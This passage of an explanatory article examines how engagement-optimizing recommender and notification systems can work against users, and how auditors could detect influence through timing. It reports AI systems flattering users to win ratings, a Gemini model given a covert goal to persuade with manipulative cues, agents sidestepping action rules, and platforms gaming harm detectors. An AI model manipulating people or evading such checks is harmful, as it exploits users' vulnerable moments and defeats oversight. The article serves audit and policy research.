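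A system can also influence the survey answers. A converted Bob would endorse his conversion, and flattery can win good ratings, as it probably did for GPT-4o. An optimizer that controls when the survey appears could learn to show it just after something pleasant happens. To prevent this, the company could have a separate team choose the times at random.

### When people disagree with themselves

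*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. The platform in the model tries to maximize users' well-being but can observe only their engagement. Some users then have long sessions that they get little out of. Changes to the platform can also steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit altogether.

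In a simple example, a person decides sensibly whether to open an app but is bad at closing it. The first ten minutes are worth 5 to them, and every minute after that subtracts 0.1 because of lost sleep, so a 20-minute session is worth 4. If the company's tests gradually stretch the session to 50 minutes, it is worth only 1, but the person still opens the app, and time spent rises by 150%. Every test looks like a success until the session reaches 70 minutes, when it is worth −1 and the person deletes the app, which cuts time spent to zero.

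People can try to teach the system what they want by refusing what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, describes someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Say that the singer's songs keep this person listening for 30 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. If the person accepts the singer's songs with probability $f$, an algorithm that maximizes listening time prefers calm music only when

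$$30 f < 10.$$

The listener therefore has to turn down a favorite singer more than two thirds of the time. Each refusal means less enjoyment now but better recommendations later. Shirali defines the burden of alignment as how far ahead people must look for this effort to be worthwhile. In the model, people who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while less patient people get whatever serves the algorithm's objective.

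A signal that takes a little effort to send can greatly reduce this burden. It could be an extra button that does nothing for the listener except show that they care enough to press it. The effort makes the signal believable. This result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the algorithm works out users' strategies and responds optimally. Real users may not know that the algorithm learns from their refusals.

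The time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues could serve a similar purpose. A limit records what someone wanted before they were tempted, and setting one takes more commitment than answering a survey. But what people plan is not always what is best for them, since they also set limits out of guilt, then exceed them and enjoy a film with friends.

### Results from real platforms

Several companies have tested rewards based on more than the next click. Li and colleagues gave survey answers from Kuaishou users their own part of the ranking model, so that the far more numerous clicks would not outweigh them. This consistently improved measures of user satisfaction in A/B tests, and the company adopted it.

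Shao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, matched Kuaishou users' survey answers more closely without training on them. Their model gives each video a predicted satisfaction score and an uncertainty, which is high when signals such as watch time and likes disagree. Training then gives more weight to comparisons involving high-uncertainty videos. This is sensible because watch time might mislead when people finish a video but never like it. But when every signal rewards the same bad habit, the signals agree and the model's uncertainty is low.

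Pinterest tried rewarding recommendations that people later came back to. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month experiment with about 12 million users in each group. The number of people who clicked on something again within seven days rose by 1.42%. The number who had sessions of at least five minutes didn't change noticeably, but those sessions became 0.41% more frequent. Returning to a recipe a week later is better evidence of its value than the first click, but it is still only behavior, and people also return to things they wish they could leave alone.

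Rewarding retention can also penalize a platform for giving users what they wanted. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment on the job platform Wantedly Visit that compared recommendations designed to keep users with recommendations designed to produce the most matches. The experiment counted users as lost if they were active before the four-week test but never during it. By that definition, someone who found a job just before the test and stopped looking counts as lost.

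None of these experiments asked people much later whether they were glad of the time they had spent. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published research on how users' experience of recommender systems changes over time, including how soon a change has an effect and how long the effect lasts. Its research team runs a news recommender with regular surveys and was considering whether it would have to pay readers to complete them. The field evidence therefore supports using surveys to improve satisfaction in the moment, but provides little information about whether people would later endorse how they spent their time.

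### Changing the reward or limiting the actions

A company can also keep the reward the same and remove some of the system's possible actions. If the team in the example rules out autoplay and upsetting items, only the message and the notification remain, and a system rewarded for return visits picks the notification. It would pick the same action under the endorsement reward, but this approach doesn't need a survey or a theory of which preferences matter. The company loses the 0.2 points of visits that autoplay would have produced and that people would have been glad about. It could recover some of these by letting users choose to turn autoplay on.

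Restrictions work particularly well for friction. Features such as autoplay, pre-ticked boxes and extra pages before a cancel button are few, and anyone can check whether a product has them. Regulators have used restrictions for the same reason. A penalty on belief change would require the company to measure beliefs, and it still would not detect any of these features.

But restricting a system's actions doesn't change how the reward ranks the ones that remain. Once the notification is chosen, the team will probably test thirty versions of it, and a reward that counts return visits will favor the version that best catches people when they are tired. Including even a rough measure of endorsement in the reward would be better than having none.

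Restrictions are also much harder to write for agents. Farquhar and colleagues point out that developers can bar an agent from permanently deleting files, but in the real world there are usually many ways to achieve the same result. A rule that a shopping agent must never add insurance to an order is easy to write and enforce, but an agent still rewarded for every policy sold could obey it and ask about insurance at every checkout until the user gives in.

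## Detecting influence that leaves no trace in the messages

Even with a better reward or a list of banned features, a company has to check how its system influences people. Reading the system's messages can reveal a guilt-laden goodbye, but it can't show that a reminder was sent at a weak moment, because a reminder sent at random has the same text.

Suppose an app's users are tired in 20 of every 100 waking hours. One system sends "Your friend posted a video" in 10 hours chosen at random. Another sends the same message only in 10 of the 20 tired hours.

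| | Random timing | Timing by tiredness |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per 100 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a message in a tired hour | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of a message in a rested hour | 10% | 0% |

The two systems differ in how their actions depend on the user's state, but a reviewer who read every message would find no difference between them.

### Google DeepMind's count of manipulative cues

Counting manipulative phrases is a poor guide to their effect, even in conversations, where the text matters most. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

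Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two supplements they preferred. About a third then turned over information cards that favored one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them toward one side. In half of these chats the model was also instructed to use specific manipulative cues, while in the other half it was instructed not to deceive people or make things up. Participants then rated their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition, investing a bonus, or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement.

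A second AI model searched the public policy chats for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, making the person doubt their sources of information, and making them doubt their own perception. The table gives the results, with the last three rows calculated from the published counts.

| | Cards | Model with covert goal only | Model told to use cues |
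|---|---|---|---|
| Responses containing a cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Participants who signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Participants who donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The instructions more than tripled the share of responses with a cue, but the two versions of the model did not differ detectably in their effects on people. Both had larger effects on opinions and signatures than the cards did. The differences in donations could be due to chance.

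Instructions to manipulate changed some beliefs in the other subjects. In the health experiments, 55% of people who started on the other side switched when the model had the instructions, compared with 41% when it had only the goal and 46% with the cards. The cards may have done well because they looked like reviews from other people. But nobody counted cues in the health or finance chats, so the experiments can't show whether the cues caused the changes. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

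Some cues may backfire. People tended to change their beliefs and behavior less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and to change their beliefs more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The experiments also can't separate action from belief very well. The researchers offered each participant a petition for the side they ended up on, so changing someone's mind also changed which petition they could sign.

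Finding the cues is also hard. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones, which people also disagreed about.

All eight cues are verbal, so an agent that politely reminded people about an app at one in the morning would score zero. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that Google DeepMind will next examine audio, video, images and what agents can do. King also cautions that behavior in these experiments does not necessarily predict behavior outside them.

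### Comparing decisions across states

A test of the policy itself compares what a system does to similar people in different states. For an action $a$, such as sending a reminder, the gap is

$$G(a) = \pi(a \mid \text{vulnerable}, x) - \pi(a \mid \text{ordinary}, x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the system takes the action and $x$ stands for whatever should be the same in both cases, such as the message and the user's normal schedule. In the opening example, the gap is zero for the first system and 50 percentage points for the second.

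The test needs one record for every decision, including decisions to do nothing, with the user's state and the probability of each action. Some systems already calculate this probability. In the notification system that Rawat describes, it is

$$\pi(\text{send} \mid s) = \sigma\big(Q(s,\text{send}) - Q(s,\text{drop})\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the system's estimate of the total reward from each choice, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. If sending has an estimated advantage of 0.4 for a rested user and 2 for a tired one, the probabilities of sending are 60% and 88%. An auditor with access to the model could change the state and recalculate these probabilities without sending anyone a message.

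*FunnelAudit* (2026) describes a related method for recommender systems. The method resets one of the company's controls, such as a quota rule, and reruns every later step that the change could affect. This can show whether the control was responsible for a recommendation, but only if someone listed that control in advance.

Companies sometimes make similar comparisons for their own purposes. Zhang and colleagues chart how Douyin's notification system treats heavy and light users at each hour of the day. An auditor would want the same chart for people who are normally asleep at a given hour or have recently tried to use the app less.

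A gap in how a system treats people in different states doesn't prove anything is wrong. A medication app should send more reminders to people who have forgotten a dose. Finding no gap is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong if nobody recorded the relevant state. A system can treat tired users differently because they scroll more slowly, even if its data don't record tiredness. Checking for this requires inferring which users are tired or lonely, and a company could use the same inferences to target them.

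### The same message at another time

Decision records show whom a system interrupts, but not how the timing affects them. A company can measure that effect by randomizing the timing while keeping the message fixed. Whenever the system is about to send a message that can wait, software sends it immediately or holds it for several hours, with equal probability. The team records the user's state at that moment, then compares what users do in the two cases before the held messages go out.

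The team should also ask people what they think of the app and, the next day, whether they were glad they had opened it. Suppose opinions of the app don't change and the other results are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Rested users | Tired users |
|---|---|---|
| Visit without the message | 10% | 10% |
| Visit with the message | 14% | 20% |
| Extra visits | 4 points | 10 points |
| Extra visits that people were glad of | 3 points | 3 points |

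The message is two and a half times as effective on tired users when measured by total visits, but equally effective on both groups when measured by visits people were glad they made. The entire six-point difference therefore comes from visits people were not glad they made.

Nobody can tell which individual visits the message caused, so the team has to survey people who got the message and people who didn't, and compare the share of all users in each group who made a visit they were glad of. Surveying only those who tapped the notification would not allow this comparison.

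The coin flip doesn't randomize tiredness, so tired users may respond differently for other reasons, such as working longer hours.

### How many users a test needs

A holdout measures the total effect of a system, including influence that nobody thought to look for. A company with a notification system could keep a random group of users on fixed reminder times for several months. Like other A/B tests, this would not show how the system had its effect, and it would miss effects that spread from one group to the other.

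A short holdout can mislead. Zhang and colleagues report live tests at Douyin of different methods for training the part of the system that decides whether to send a message. One method raised activity at first, but the gain later fell close to zero. The method they chose produced a gain that grew steadily before leveling off.

Holdouts also have to be large, because the effects are small. A common rule for the number of users in each group is

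$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of users who are active and $d$ is the smallest difference in that share that the test should detect. The rule gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

Douyin's system raised active days by 0.2843%. Suppose that 60% of users are active on a given day. The relative rise of 0.2843% is then an absolute rise of 0.6 × 0.002843, or about 0.0017, which takes the share from 60% to 60.17%. The calculation is

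$$n = \frac{16 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.0017058^2} \approx 1.3 \text{ million users per group}.$$

Because the rule squares $d$, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that the first version of a new notification system at Kuaishou raised daily active users by 0.126%. Under the same assumption about activity, detecting that effect would take about 6.7 million users per group.

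The rule applies to activity measured on a single day. Counting each person's active days over two weeks makes the test more precise, but the gain is limited because people who are active one day tend to be active the next. If the correlation between any two days were 0.5, the Douyin example would still need about 700,000 users per group.

A company with a billion users can easily run such a test, since two groups of 1.3 million each would be about a quarter of 1% of its users. An outside team with 1,000 people in each group could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6.2 percentage points, which is 36 times the effect in the Douyin example.

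Knowing which users are affected greatly reduces the number the test needs. If the whole effect occurred among 5% of users, it would be about 3.4 points within that group, and the test would need only about 3,300 of those users on each side. But an outside team usually lacks the data to identify them.

### Looking for reward schedules in behavior

A record of people's choices might itself reveal that a system has been steering them. In 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, proposed a way to detect reward schedules designed to do this, like those in the earlier laboratory games where people came to favor one of two equally rewarding options. It has three steps:

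1. Fit a very small neural network, with four internal units, to logs of people's choices and the rewards that followed.
2. Use the network to calculate a "fixed point" for each person. This is the preference they would settle into if the same thing kept happening, such as choosing the first option and getting nothing.
3. Compare each person's fixed point with the natural range, and flag those outside it.

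In a two-option game, the fixed point for choosing the first option without a reward was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 when an adversarial system controlled the rewards. The abstract gives these values in logits, or log-odds. If positive values mean a preference for the first option, the adversary would have taught people to keep choosing it even when it gave them no reward. A person who kept choosing it and getting nothing would settle at choosing it about 75% of the time under the adversary, compared with 44% under ordinary conditions.

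George and colleagues wrote two abstracts under the same title, with the same main numbers but different accounts of the mechanism. In one, they say that adversaries "reshape the entire attractor landscape", meaning the whole pattern of preferences that people settle into. In the other, they say that adversaries change only specific parts of it. In the two-option game, they found a significant shift after unrewarded choices but not after rewarded ones. The second account fits that result better, although a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that nothing changed. If the change is narrow, an auditor could miss it by checking the wrong part.

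They also report that people's fixed points beforehand predict their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. This could be less impressive than it sounds, because if susceptibility means how far a person moves from their starting point, the slope would be near −1 even if the starting point barely predicted where the person ended up.

The reported results come from two laboratory tasks, and nobody has yet tested the method on a deployed product, although one abstract calls it deployable. A real app offers thousands of choices, and it is often unclear what counts as a reward. The method also needs a reference group that nobody has steered, which may not exist if every user gets the same system. People's habits also change for ordinary reasons, such as a new job. An auditor who flagged everyone outside the middle 95% of the natural range would flag about 50,000 of a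 million users even if nobody had been manipulated. The method seems more promising for comparing randomly assigned groups than for identifying individual victims.

### Audits from outside a platform

Outside researchers can open their own accounts and record what a platform shows them. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 personas. It read every post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

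The researchers gave accounts with the same persona different visible details, such as age. They then compared

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_1, b] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_0, b],$$

where $Y$ could be the share of toxic posts an account saw, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are two versions of its profile, and $b$ is the persona's fixed way of behaving. Comparing real people of different ages wouldn't isolate the platform's response to age, because older and younger people also behave differently.

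The ranked feed showed more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. Changing the visible details made little difference on average, but the effects varied between personas. About twice as many effects on individual personas were statistically significant as chance would predict. An audit that measured only averages would have missed this variation.

The method could test whether a platform treats accounts differently when they open the app at two in the morning. But the accounts don't get tired or lonely, so researchers can detect only the platform's responses to signals they think to imitate. The accounts also can't show how a real person would react or whether that person would later be glad of it. Morosini and colleagues say that experiments run by platforms provide the strongest evidence about cause and effect, but are rare and depend on the company's willingness.

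The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their services' risks and undergo independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the resulting documents don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. Auditors can still disagree with a company. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to verify all visitors' ages. But anyone can see whether a site checks ages, while finding out whether a system targets tired users requires its decision records.

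Companies can also optimize for a test once it is published. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how a platform could improve a safety score by switching to equivalent content that the detector rates as less harmful. Suppose half of a chatbot's goodbyes are guilt trips, and a detector scores one wording 0.9 and another, equally manipulative wording 0.1. If the other goodbyes score zero, switching from the first wording to the second lowers the average from 0.45 to 0.05, although the chatbot still uses guilt just as often.

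Their remedy is to give every version in a group of equivalents the group's highest score, which would return the average to 0.45. Someone still has to decide which versions are equivalent, and the researchers tested the method only on synthetic examples. It also covers only changes in how a platform presents the same content, so a company judged on the notifications it sends after midnight could still avoid the measure by sending them at 11:55 p.m.

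### What access rules could change

Outside researchers have lost access to some platform data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Boutopoulou asks who will independently check whether measures such as Meta's new limits for teenagers work. Access to public posts would help only a little, because notifications are private.

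The Digital Services Act could give researchers more information. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to share data with researchers and explain their algorithms to regulators. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of search engines with these duties in August 2026, so they now extend to a chatbot.

Researchers have been able to request companies' internal data since October 2025. By May 20, 2026, they had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In July, the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para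 cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

The law also doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. Such datasets would be nearly useless for detecting influence through timing. In the opening example, they would show 10 messages per 100 hours for both systems.

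To tell those systems apart, researchers would need records of individual decisions, with identities removed, and enough information about users' states to compare them. Results from past A/B tests and holdouts would also help, since the companies have already done the randomizing. So would records from systems that make some choices at random to keep learning, such as the one Rawat describes. *When Category Means Move* (2026) notes that randomized recommendation records allow unbiased evaluation when researchers know how the randomization worked, so companies would have to disclose that too.

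Access to existing data doesn't let researchers run new experiments. If a company has never randomized the timing of its messages or asked people whether they were glad they visited, its data won't include those results. Regulators could require some of these measurements. According to Burnat and Davidson, the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommender systems. A platform could then ask people whether they were glad they visited as part of the same A/B test that measures visits.
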